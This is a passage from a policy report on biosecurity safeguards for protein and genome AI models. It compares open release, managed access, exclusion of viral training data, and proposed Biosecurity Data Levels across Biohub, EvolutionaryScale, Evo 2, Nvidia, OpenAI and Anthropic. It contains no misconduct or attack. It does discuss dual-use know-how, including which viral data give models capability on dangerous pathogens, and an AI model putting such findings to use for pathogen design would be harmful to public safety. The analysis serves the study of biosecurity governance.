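For the May release, it assessed five components: ESMC, ESMFold2, the Atlas, the binder design system and a set of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders are small models that break ESMC's internal calculations into about 16,000 features that people can interpret, many of them related to what a protein does. Most developers that do any assessment cover only the main model. A review that also covers the dataset and the design method is more useful, because an attacker could combine them.

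Biohub also evaluated, before release, how much the models would help with particular tasks relevant to misuse. It put the details in an appendix to the models' preprint, while the model cards, the short descriptions that accompany the downloads, give only the outcome. DeepMind published no such results for AlphaFold 3.

Jassi Pannu, one of the preprint's authors, had earlier proposed testing biological models for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on lists of pathogens. Biohub's tests of particular tasks resemble that proposal. Pannu is a director at Biohub and also holds posts at Johns Hopkins University, according to Biohub's staff profile. Having a specialist among the authors probably improved the review, but it also means the review was not independent.

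As an additional safeguard, Biohub's hosted platform detects and restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption through Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, which states that approval may take up to 30 days. Biohub thus uses managed access for a small set of sensitive uses and lets everyone else use the platform freely.

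But anyone who doesn't want to wait can download the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the largest ESMC model takes up about 12 gigabytes, so a laboratory with one good graphics card could probably run it. Hugging Face counted about 274,000 downloads of ESMFold2 in one month, though some may be repeat downloads. Biohub asks users to follow its acceptable use policy, but the MIT license doesn't limit what they use the models for.

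The filter also covers only Biohub's own platform. Rives told Reuters that other companies' platforms would offer the models too, and each of those hosts would have to decide whether to screen requests. The filter therefore mainly hinders people who lack the skill or equipment to run the models elsewhere.

### Viral data in ESMC and ESMFold2

Biohub does not appear to have excluded viral sequences from ESMC's training data. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists three sources: the public protein collection UniRef and two large sets of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil, oceans and other environments. It doesn't mention removing viruses from any of them. The spike protein in ESM-2's training data came from UniRef, so ESMC probably learned from viral proteins too.

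Biohub's model card for ESMFold2 likewise lists the Protein Data Bank and the AlphaFold database as training data and mentions no exclusions. The Protein Data Bank contains many viral structures.

The team chose ESMC's training data before it moved to Biohub. Sal Candido, a Biohub vice president, said in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team had built ESMC about a year and a half earlier, while still at EvolutionaryScale. Biohub would have had to retrain the model to exclude viruses afterward.

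Biohub could probably have afforded this, by a rough estimate. Biohub reports that training the largest ESMC model took 2.37 × 10^23 computing operations. If a modern GPU performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, one training run would take about 165,000 GPU-hours and cost about $330,000. Retraining ESMFold2 on top of the new version would have added to that cost. The total would be more than the annual grant of the university group in the earlier example, but not much for an organization of Biohub's size. Biohub may have thought that the safety benefit did not justify worse performance on viruses, which vaccine researchers also study.

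### Why Biohub considered open release acceptable

Biohub says that its risk assessments informed the decision to publish the weights, and that openness lets other scientists evaluate, reproduce and build on its work. It also considered the similar tools already available, as DeepMind did in its review of AlphaFold 3.

Alternatives existed by 2026. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that other open-source models had also achieved impressive results at predicting how proteins interact. Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with all of them.

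Biohub also advertises ESMFold2 as matching or outperforming AlphaFold 3. This doesn't contradict its safety case, since a model can be much better at designing cancer drugs without being much more useful to an attacker. But if each model is compared only with those already available, every open release raises the baseline for the next comparison. A series of releases could each look safe because each adds little risk, even if the total increase is large.

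Carter and Butchello would probably have recommended more caution. Their framework places even a broad protein foundation model without experimental validation at level 2, which calls for a basic check on anyone who downloads it. Laboratory tests have validated designs made with software built on ESMC, yet Biohub doesn't check who downloads the weights.

### Comparing the three employers

The table treats EvolutionaryScale's two model families separately because it released them on different terms.

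| Employer and models | Main income | Access to the largest model | Viral data excluded | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: ESM-2 | Advertising | Anyone could download it | No | None apparently published |
| EvolutionaryScale: ESM3 | Investors and planned sales to drug companies | Server only | Yes, in the small open version | Promised before public deployment |
| EvolutionaryScale: ESMC | Investors and fees from customers | Server only | None stated | Promised before public deployment |
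| Biohub: ESMC and ESMFold2 | Philanthropy | Anyone can download it | None stated | Done for all five components |

Meta and Biohub didn't depend on selling protein models, and each gave away the largest model in its release. EvolutionaryScale needed paying customers and kept its largest models on a server. The 6-billion-parameter ESMC model is the best evidence for the secrecy explanation, because EvolutionaryScale and Biohub seem to have had the same model. It was as capable in 2026 as in 2024, but Biohub, its new owner, didn't need to charge for it.

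However, Biohub's May release left out the two larger versions of ESM3, which Qureshi and colleagues still described that month as available only through a server. Biohub doesn't appear to have given a reason, and commercial secrecy alone would not easily explain why it held them back. It may have considered a large model that generates proteins riskier than one that describes them. Or it may have expected little demand, since the 98-billion-parameter version would take up nearly 200 gigabytes and few laboratories could run it.

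Risk review followed a different pattern from access. Meta was by far the richest of the three developers but seems to have published no review of ESM-2, whereas Biohub, a nonprofit, assessed every part of its release. A developer can therefore take biosecurity seriously without being a company or having a product to protect, and being a rich company was not enough to ensure a published review. Biohub's filter is particularly hard to explain as a business decision, because it inconveniences users of a free service and protects no revenue.

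But Biohub's assessments have not yet been shown to stop a release. Biohub released all five components openly, at least in part because the team judged the risks acceptable. That judgment may well have been right, but when a review always ends in release, outsiders can't tell from the outcome alone whether it was careful or a formality. The published evaluations make it easier for other scientists to judge how careful the review was.

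EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for its open version of ESM3. A few months later it published the weights of two ESMC models, apparently without filtering their training data. The reason may be that a user can prompt ESM3 to generate a protein with a particular function, while ESMC has to be combined with other software to design proteins.

### Other explanations for the changes

The contrast between Meta and Biohub could be due to timing rather than the employer. When Meta released ESM-2 in 2022, the biodesign statement and most of the current guidance on safeguards did not exist. By 2026, a developer of a prominent protein model could expect questions about biosecurity, and Meta might review its models too if it still had a protein team.

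Competition had also increased. When ESMC was published in 2026, it was about a year and a half old, and the field had several strong open alternatives. EvolutionaryScale might eventually have published it even if the company had remained independent, much as DeepMind relaxed the license on AlphaFold 3's code. The purchase by a philanthropy is probably a better explanation for how complete the release was, with no limits on commercial use, than for the release itself.

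Training the largest ESMC model took more than twice the computing power at which President Biden's 2023 order required reporting, but that requirement had lapsed well before Biohub published the weights.

The staff overlap across all three employers makes them easier to compare but limits what the comparison can show about other developers. Rives and his colleagues brought their commitments to responsible development with them to Biohub, so the risk reviews there may be as much a result of the team as of the nonprofit. Rives also kept posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Broad Institute, according to Biohub's *Alex Rives*. Most academic developers lack Biohub's resources and have no safety team. The case shows that a noncommercial developer can review its models thoroughly, but not that an ordinary university laboratory would do so if it had the money.

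A better test of Biohub's motives would come if its safety team considered a model too dangerous to publish. Because Biohub doesn't depend on selling access, withholding the weights would be much stronger evidence of concern about misuse than the same decision by EvolutionaryScale. The largest version of ESM3, which Biohub has not released, could already be such a test if Biohub explained why.

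## Leaving viral sequences out of training data

EvolutionaryScale filtered viral sequences out of the training data for its open ESM3 model, then trained the model and published the weights. The filtering required no server, user checks or special license. A university laboratory that trains its own model could do the same, so data exclusion is a useful test of the cost explanation. If money were the only barrier, university laboratories would seldom restrict access but would often exclude data.

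Developers very rarely exclude viral sequences from training data. Epoch AI counted only 6 models with filtered data among the 1,174 in its database that aren't frontier LLMs.

Exclusion also mostly avoids conflict with journals' and funders' sharing rules. The Evo 2 team left out many viruses and still released its training data, code and weights, which made Evo 2 the largest fully open AI model at the time, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The remaining explanations are drawbacks other than the cost of servers, doubts about whether exclusion works, and a belief that it is unnecessary.

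### What the ESM3 and Evo teams removed

EvolutionaryScale states on the model card for the open version of ESM3 that it removed data related to viruses. It also removed some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of select agents and toxins, which the government regulates because of the harm they could do. It filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The company said it took these steps for safety.

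The ESM3 team found that excluding viral sequences from the training data made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, as intended, with little loss of accuracy on other proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these results.

The developers of the two Evo models made a narrower exclusion. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, but kept more than two million genomes of bacteriophages, or phages. This probably mattered little for the first Evo, which was trained only on the genomes of single-celled organisms and phages. Evo 2 was also trained on the genomes of humans, plants and other complex life, so the missing viruses left a real gap in a dataset that otherwise covered all life.

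The Evo 2 team left certain viruses out of the training data to reduce misuse, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. When the researchers prompted the model to write genomes for the excluded viruses, they got only random DNA. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving these viruses. Its developers still reported robust performance across all domains of life.

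These checks show that Evo 2, as released, performs poorly on the excluded viruses. They can't show how much of this weakness came from the exclusion, because nobody has trained an otherwise identical model with the viruses left in. Some viral tasks might have been too hard for Evo 2 even with that data.

### The AI Security Institute's comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked with academics to make the missing comparison between protein models trained with and without viral data. Maiwald and colleagues trained many versions of Meta's ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so any difference between two models of the same size should come mainly from the removed data.

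The researchers tried four filters. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins along with similar proteins from other organisms. They tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting mutation effects that other scientists had measured in the laboratory, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The table gives the results of removing all viral proteins.

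| Task | Effect on viral proteins | Effect on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden amino acids | Worse at every model size | Almost none |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | Clearly worse only in the two largest models | Almost none |
| Predicting contacts within a protein | Worse from 150 million parameters up, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model | 0.6 percentage points better in the largest model |

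Excluding viral sequences made more difference as the models grew. On the mutation task, Maiwald and colleagues scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations matched the laboratory ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one. The filtered model therefore gained about 36% as much from greater size as the unfiltered model on viral proteins (plausible range 13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins.

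Larger models learn more from viral data, so they lose more capability when those data are excluded. Exclusion therefore works best for developers of large models, which would otherwise be the most capable, and less well for a typical university group. For models with 150 million parameters or fewer, the researchers found no significant loss on the mutation task, which is probably the closest of the three to something an attacker would want. A laboratory with a small model could go to the trouble of excluding viruses and get little protection in return.

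Losses also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the largest model's loss on the fill-in task. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on the mutation task. The unfiltered ESM-2 models were best at retroviruses and are fairly weak on viruses in general compared with other protein models. A model that handles more viral families well might lose more from exclusion, but nobody has tested this.

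Maiwald and colleagues list other limits. They trained each model only once, because training is expensive, so they are less sure of the differences between model sizes. They also stopped training earlier than Meta had, while the effect was still growing, which suggests that it would be larger in a fully trained model. Most importantly, they measured how well a model understands viral proteins, and no test yet converts such a score into the risk of an attack.

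Leaving viral sequences out of training data does not give lasting protection once a model's weights are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that exclusion is not a robust safeguard unless someone also controls access to the model or the data.

The study provides evidence against one of the doubts that Carter and colleagues heard in 2024, when many experts expected models to do well on sequences outside their training data. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on a viral family depended largely on whether the training data included that family. But the study came out in October 2026, after developers had made every decision recorded in Epoch AI's database. Before then, a laboratory considering exclusion had little evidence beyond the results for ESM3 and Evo 2.

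### The work of choosing what to remove

Excluding viral sequences costs much less than running a restricted server, but it still takes work because the developer first has to decide which sequences are dangerous. EvolutionaryScale and the Evo teams chose different sequences to exclude.

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu said that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, leaving some "to make their best guess". Allison Berke of RAND described a deeper problem in Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, which is that scientists don't know how training data translate into capability. A short list of exclusions may be enough if a model needs data on a particular virus to reproduce it, but the list has to be much longer if the model can work out that virus from its relatives.

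Applying an exclusion rule takes some care. Public databases label most sequences with the organism they came from, but Maiwald and colleagues still had to correct their categories by hand. For the broadest filter, they also had to search for proteins from other organisms that closely resembled viral ones.

If a biologist spent two weeks on this at the $54 an hour used in the earlier budget, the work would cost about $4,300. That is 5% of the yearly cost of the cheaper restricted server, and the laboratory would pay it only once. Nearly any group that can train a model could afford that, but it may have more trouble finding a biologist who knows which viral data matter.

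Evo 2's first preprint lists as authors Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford, who both write about the governance of biological AI. As with Biohub's risk review, having a specialist as an author seems to accompany more careful work, but it is impossible to tell whether the specialists prompted the exclusion or the team recruited them because it already cared about biosecurity.

### Retraining and testing

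Leaving out viral sequences takes almost no extra computing if the developer decides to do it before training, since the model trains on fewer sequences, but a developer who decides afterward has to train the model again.

Meta trained ESM-2 on about a trillion tokens. Retraining a 650-million-parameter model on that much data would cost about $5,400, and a 3-billion-parameter model about $25,000, based on the rule of thumb and GPU prices used earlier for ESM3 and ESMC. The larger sum is a tenth of the $250,000 annual grant in the earlier example. A group with that grant could afford the retraining, but the expense would be painful, particularly if the group had already written its paper. Retraining a model as large as Evo 2 could cost millions of dollars.

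A group that first hears about biosecurity from a journal's reviewers will have to retrain its model to exclude viral sequences. The forms that CEPI and UKRI introduced in 2026 come early enough for a group to exclude them without retraining.

A developer can check whether exclusion worked by testing the filtered model on viral tasks, as the Evo 2 team did. But to measure properly how much ability the exclusion removed, it would also need to train a second model on the full data. That would double the computing bill and create the model the developer was trying not to make. Few laboratories would do this for a safeguard that isn't required.

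### What virologists and vaccine designers lose

Leaving out viral sequences probably does the most harm to other scientists. A developer can give a vaccine designer access to a restricted server and refuse a stranger, but excluding the data weakens the model equally for both. Curtis and colleagues argue that protein design tools will help to identify new pathogens, speed up diagnostics and develop treatments in a pandemic. A model trained without viral proteins is likely to be a poor choice for that work.

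The harm to science depends on how broadly the developer excludes viral sequences. In the institute's 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the one that covered only human viruses, but increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 60%. The narrow filter removed just 0.11% of all entries, so it achieved most of the effect while keeping the data on bacteriophages and on most viruses of animals and plants. A developer who wants some protection with little harm to science would do better with a narrow filter, although it removes data on the most harmful human viruses, for which people most need vaccines.

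Evo and Evo 2 designed phages, which scientists hope can treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. The designs depended on phage genomes in the models' training data, so a broad filter that removed all viruses, like the one EvolutionaryScale apparently used, would have prevented them.

The institute's results also give a rough idea of how much exclusion lowers a model's rank in published comparisons. Maiwald and colleagues used 217 sets of measurements from ProteinGym, the collection of tests on which GEMME ranked tenth, and 31 of the sets concern viral proteins. In the 3-billion-parameter model, exclusion lowered the average score on those 31 by 0.124, which alone lowers the simple average across all 217 by about 0.018. That drop is small, but it could move a model down several places when competing models have similar scores. A company whose customers design enzymes or cancer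 drugs may care less about a lower rank than a laboratory that hopes for citations.

Companies also benefit from having several versions of a model. EvolutionaryScale could publish a small filtered version and keep the larger ones on a server. A university group usually trains one good model and publishes it, so no user gets the benefit of any data the group leaves out.

Researchers are working on a way to avoid that choice. They confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to a small set of its parameters, so that the developer can delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. But someone would have to decide who gets the complete version, and the university would again need the server and user checks that excluding viral sequences was supposed to make unnecessary.

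### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke, Pannu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data would probably contribute to dangerous capabilities in an AI model. Each level would have its own conditions for access.

| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
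|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Screening in advance |

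The boundary between levels 0 and 1 is close to the one the Evo teams chose, because it leaves bacteriophages at level 0. A laboratory that wanted to exclude data could adopt the same boundary without hiring a biosecurity specialist.

The access rules would apply only to new data. Viral proteins already in public databases would remain there, and anyone training a protein model would still have to decide whether to use them. The proposal would spare developers that decision for data from future experiments, which may be the most sensitive, but for existing sequences it offers only a voluntary classification.

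Under the proposal, Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal its decision. The rules would cover companies as well as government-funded scientists, unlike much past US policy on risky research. Restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak would be lifted, because sharing data quickly then greatly benefits public health.

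For the upper levels, scientists would work inside trusted research environments, secure computer systems where they bring their code to the data so that the data never leave. Health researchers already use them for patient records. Such systems are expensive, especially with enough computing power to train AI models, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use. Without that money, the proposal would replace a cheap safeguard with one that many universities couldn't afford.

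More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls, though not these particular levels, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The proposal describes the levels as hypotheses that need testing. The levels are based on the assumption that models gain capabilities closely related to their training data, and they would need revision if models turned out to generalize well from ordinary sequences.

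The AI Security Institute's results mostly support that assumption. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families. Controls on a few families could therefore work without weakening models on the rest. But the study tested only one type of model and only sequence data, so it provides little evidence about levels 2 to 4, which mostly concern experimental measurements.

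### What the phage designers said about safeguards

The Stanford and Arc Institute researchers who designed the phages published their work in *Science* on August 6, 2026. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) treats data exclusion as one of the main protections. The paper calls this safeguard "inherent" in the model and says it prevents Evo 2, as originally trained, from designing viruses that infect humans or other eukaryotes.

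They also chose to work with phages that infect only a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and they took precautions beyond those normal for such work. King and colleagues advise anyone who designs whole genomes to consult both safety and security professionals throughout the project. That would be easy at Stanford, but perhaps not at a small university that has no such professionals.

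Brian Hie, who led the work, does not seem to regard AI-designed viruses as a great danger. In Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), he acknowledges that people could misuse modified versions of Evo 2, but considers existing pathogens a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that developers can build safety checks into an AI model, whereas evolution has none, and that tools like Evo 2 will help people defend against natural and deliberate outbreaks. He also told IFLScience for *In a world first, scientists used AI to generate a genome* that the potential upside "far outweighs the risk".

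Many of the protein designers Curtis and colleagues surveyed hold a similar view, but Hie's team still excluded the viruses. A developer can think an attack is unlikely and still take a precaution that has little downside and leaves the model open.

Outside scientists disagreed about how much protection the work needed. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that the risk is lower than with chatbots, because scientists must test each design in the laboratory and most designs fail. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins were more worried. In a commentary in *Science*, they called the exclusion "commendable" but doubted that everyone would be so careful, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They also wrote that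 nobody should use such methods to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

No rule required the Evo teams to exclude any data. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a coauthor of the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal, told Scientific American that developers who want to be responsible often lack official guidance, and that "we're running on a lot of goodwill."

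### Why exclusion is rare

The figure of 6 in 1,174 exaggerates how often developers could have excluded data but didn't. A tool that designs small molecules may have no viral sequences to remove, and a group that fine-tunes someone else's model didn't choose the original data. But even if only 200 of the models had come from developers who trained them from scratch on broad collections of sequences, the 6 would be 3% of them.

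A shortage of money for servers can't explain why developers seldom exclude viral sequences from training data. Offering a model only through an API costs more than excluding data, yet it seems to be more common. About 45 models in Epoch AI's database are API-only, so even if all 22 frontier LLMs are among them, about 23 other models run only on their developers' servers. Developers evidently pay for servers when they have a commercial or practical reason to, whereas excluding data brings them no income.

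A lack of expertise more plausibly limits what universities can do. Most machine-learning groups don't have the knowledge to choose which sequences to leave out, and until 2026 they had no published classification to copy. Free hosting would not help with this, but a short list of recommended exclusions might if laboratories received it before they began training.

Incentives also matter, though they come more from competition than from formal rules. Excluding viral sequences lowers a model's score on viral tests and draws complaints from virologists. Nobody can measure the biosecurity benefit, and journals and funders rarely reward it.

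It is harder to infer from the rarity of exclusion what developers believe about the risk. Some have surely considered it and decided that their models are harmless, and for a small model they may be right that exclusion would change little. But Hie's example shows that a developer can think the risk is modest and still exclude viral sequences, so low concern does not fully explain why exclusion is rare. Many laboratories may never have made a decision. Standard protein databases include viral sequences by default, and a developer who doesn't think about biosecurity has no reason to remove them.

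## Where the division between universities and companies breaks down

Developers who consider misuse before releasing a model do not divide neatly between universities and companies. A three-person team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a risk review of a model trained entirely on viruses. Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, let anyone download a protein design model, with a safety notice that advised users to test their designs. Cases like these suggest that safeguards depend less on the type of employer than on something else about the project.

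A few exceptions don't rule out a real difference between universities and companies. If companies added safeguards to 10% of their biological models and universities to 1%, some university models would still have them and most company models would not. But individual cases can show what careful developers have in common, which can't be learned from Epoch AI's counts.

### The Wisconsin team's risk review

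Protein Set Transformer treats a virus as a set of proteins. Meta's ESM-2 first turns each protein into a list of numbers. Protein Set Transformer then uses these lists and each protein's position in the genome to produce a description of the whole virus. Scientists can use this description to find distant relatives of a virus or predict which organism it infects. The team trained the model on 103,589 viral genomes, mostly from the sea and other natural environments. Most of the viruses with a known or predictable host infect bacteria.

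Martin, Gitter and Anantharaman (2025) explain in *Protein Set Transformer* why they considered the risk low. Only 0.2% of the training viruses, or about 200, infect humans. Four of those, all Ebola or Marburg viruses, are on a US government list of bioterrorism agents. Another 1% or so infect mammals in general. The researchers gave the model no information about which host each virus infects, so they expected such a small group to have little influence. The model also works with whole proteins rather than individual DNA letters, so it would be hard to turn its output back into a genome.

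The team then consulted three experts in biological machine learning and data science, who all supported releasing the code and weights. Two saw no greater threat from the model than from ESM-2. The third had no general concerns but acknowledged that unforeseen problems could arise.

The argument about small numbers is weaker than the one about whole proteins, because the AI Security Institute's results for human viruses suggest that even a small share of the training data can matter. ESM-2, which supplies the Wisconsin model's inputs, had also been trained on viral proteins. But a model that describes viruses is much less useful to an attacker than one that generates their genomes.

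The choice of experts was also a weakness, since the paper does not describe any of them as a biosecurity specialist. ESM-2 is a low standard for comparison because Meta seems never to have published a risk assessment of it.

Even so, this review was more than most developers do, and the team did it on a small budget, without needing a company's resources. Martin and colleagues say the step that needed the most computation was running ESM-2. For the larger version of their model, running it on the training data took less than 14 hours on one GPU, which would cost about $27 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

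It is harder to say why this team did a review when so few others have. One possible reason is contact with specialists, since Gitter wrote the recommendations of the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* with several biosecurity researchers. But the workshop took place in January 2025, and Curtis and colleagues had already cited the review in 2024, so the review may have led to those contacts instead. The paper also mentions the precautions taken for AlphaFold 3, Evo and ESM3, so better-known developers may have set an example.

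### Nvidia's open models

Among companies, Meta and EvolutionaryScale both released ESM models openly. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run AI models, so it probably gains when more people use a protein model and has little commercial reason to keep the weights private.

Nvidia's Proteina-Complexa designs binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, by generating a protein's sequence and the position of every atom together. Nvidia posted the paper with several academic coauthors on March 16, 2026, according to Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026). The researchers and the company Manifold Bio tested more than a million designs against 127 targets and found binders for 86. Nvidia's project page, *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute*, gives a figure of 115 and also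 reports strong binders against Nipah virus. Such a binder is more likely to become a treatment than a weapon, but it shows that the model can work with dangerous viruses.

The *Safety & Security Subcard* that Nvidia publishes with the model recommends further tests, on computers and in the laboratory, before anyone uses the proteins. Nvidia released the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use it for almost any purpose. The subcard also refers to the principle of least privilege, a security rule that gives people only the access they need, but that rule can't limit what outsiders do with weights they have downloaded.

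Nvidia takes a similar approach with other models. It distributes a packaged version of the University of Washington's RFdiffusion and makes users responsible for evaluating their designs and following safety regulations. The model card for its RNA model, *RNAPro Public Best 500M*, has much the same wording, including a request that developers address "unforeseen product misuse". Nvidia evidently has a process for documenting safety, but in these passages it leaves the safety work itself to whoever downloads the model.

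Shiying. H and ptnhean count a model card disclaimer about potential misuse as a biosecurity action, whereas Epoch AI requires a concrete step. A survey that used the looser definition could credit Nvidia for a standard disclaimer and make companies look more careful than they are.

### Who decides in a joint project

Nvidia also worked with the nonprofit Arc Institute and several universities on Evo 2, and the developers left many viruses out of its training data. Epoch AI names Evo 2 as one of the few biology-specific models with both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It is not clear which partner proposed these precautions.

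Responsibility is even more spread out for RFD4-Proteina, a protein design model that the Institute for Protein Design and Nvidia released on October 21, 2026. It combines the institute's RFdiffusion line with Proteina-Complexa. The idea came from a conversation in David Baker's laboratory, according to the institute's *The Communal Brain Behind RFD4-Proteina* (2026). In computer tests, the model's success rates were five to ten times higher than those of earlier methods, and it produced designs five to ten times faster.

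*Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (UW Medicine, 2026) names three University of Washington doctoral students as leaders of the project, alongside Kieran Didi, a visiting student from Oxford who also works for Nvidia. Nvidia hosts the weights, and Rosetta Commons hosts the code. *RFD4-Proteina Improves Computational Protein Design through Open Science and Collaboration* (Colbert, 2026) adds that two of the developers were fellows of the OpenFold Consortium, which develops open protein software. According to *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (Stiffler, 2026), a foundation set up by Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the institute a computing grant that Baker called "transformational".

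*RFD4-Proteina*, the project page for a model from the Institute for Protein Design and Nvidia, lists 60 authors, of whom 7 give Nvidia as an affiliation and one gives another company. Epoch AI's older list required at least 30% of authors to be from industry for a project to count as joint. With only 13%, this model would count as purely academic despite Nvidia's involvement.

None of the partners has clearly said who, if anyone, decided about safeguards. UW Medicine's announcement presents openness as a benefit and doesn't mention misuse. This is only weak evidence that nobody reviewed the risks, because developers don't usually document risk reviews in news releases. But with so many partners, each could reasonably have assumed that another had considered safeguards. Nvidia could have put conditions on downloading the weights, and the students could have changed the training data.

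The team did change the training data, but for another reason. Late in development, protein designers noticed that the model was producing helices (a common type of protein coil) that were too long. The team traced the problem to examples in the training data and filtered them out. Epoch AI would not count this as a safeguard, because the aim was better designs. But it shows that an academic team can find the time to filter its data when its colleagues care about the result.

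The Institute for Protein Design hosted the summit that led to the biodesign statement, and it says it has a responsibility to create technologies "that do not increase security risks". It is also strongly committed to openness. In the institute's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), Baker argued that letting researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" download the same code multiplies the rate of discovery. Baker also leads the science of a new project with the Allen Institute and Fred Hutch Cancer Center, which has promised in advance to make its models open, according to UW Medicine's *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature's design rules*. Anyone who later found a serious risk in one of those models and wanted to withhold it would have to argue for breaking that promise.

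Nvidia's involvement is a poor predictor of whether a model will have safeguards. The company took part in Evo 2, which had several safeguards, and in two protein design models with no publicly known measures specifically against misuse. The lead partner or the type of data may have mattered more. Evo 2 was trained on whole genomes, and a team assembling genomes from every kind of organism has to decide explicitly whether to include viruses.

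### Vetted access at frontier LLM companies

The largest differences may be among companies. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a language model for life scientists, in April 2026, and later trained GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI says in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* that it trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and that its main safeguard is controlling who can use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind*, anyone who wants API access must pass an eligibility review and get approval for their organization.

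This is managed access much as Carter and Butchello describe it, except that a large company pays for the vetting. It also avoids one of the main drawbacks of refusals, that they hinder vaccine researchers as well as attackers. In May 2026 OpenAI added a program for developers of biodefense and pandemic preparedness tools, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage, and that this requires giving vetted partners more capable tools than the public gets.

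Besides vetting, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists monitoring, enforcement against users who break the rules, security controls, and red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat the company's protections. These measures require permanent staff. OpenAI says it is not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

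Anthropic has made a similar choice. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, which include tighter security for model weights and filters to block help with biological and other weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests behind such decisions and found no strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. It still judged Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests left open a plausible risk. Anthropic has continued to test its models for dangerous biological capabilities, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

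Anthropic restricted its model because it could not rule out a risk, whereas many protein designers facing similar uncertainty want evidence of a risk before they restrict a model. This is partly because a chatbot has millions of users, most of whom know little biology, while a protein model mainly helps people who already have some expertise. But the two groups disagree at least as much about who should bear the burden of proof as about the facts.

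Some LLM developers are less cautious. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from 10 major developers with dangerous biology questions. One model refused fewer than 10% of them, while another refused almost all. Most of these developers are companies, so the division between universities and companies can't explain such a wide range. The results match more closely with whether a model's weights are open, since even the open-weight model that refused most often refused less than half of the questions. However, many of the models that seldom refused were also older or smaller, which could account for some of the gap.

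Refusal rates can be a misleading measure of safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 might score poorly on a refusal test because OpenAI deliberately trained it to answer, but users are vetted, so a stranger can't get access to it as easily as to an open-weight model. Open-weight models have no vetting to make up for a low refusal rate.

A small biotech company has much more in common with a university laboratory than with OpenAI. Ekins, for example, had an AI model that could design nerve agents but nobody else to oversee its use. NTI's *Risky Business* likewise contrasts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have at least begun to address misuse, with many developers of biological models. NTI has developed a method for screening what users submit to protein design tools, which could help companies without a biosecurity team, provided they run their models on a server.

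### Comparing the predictors

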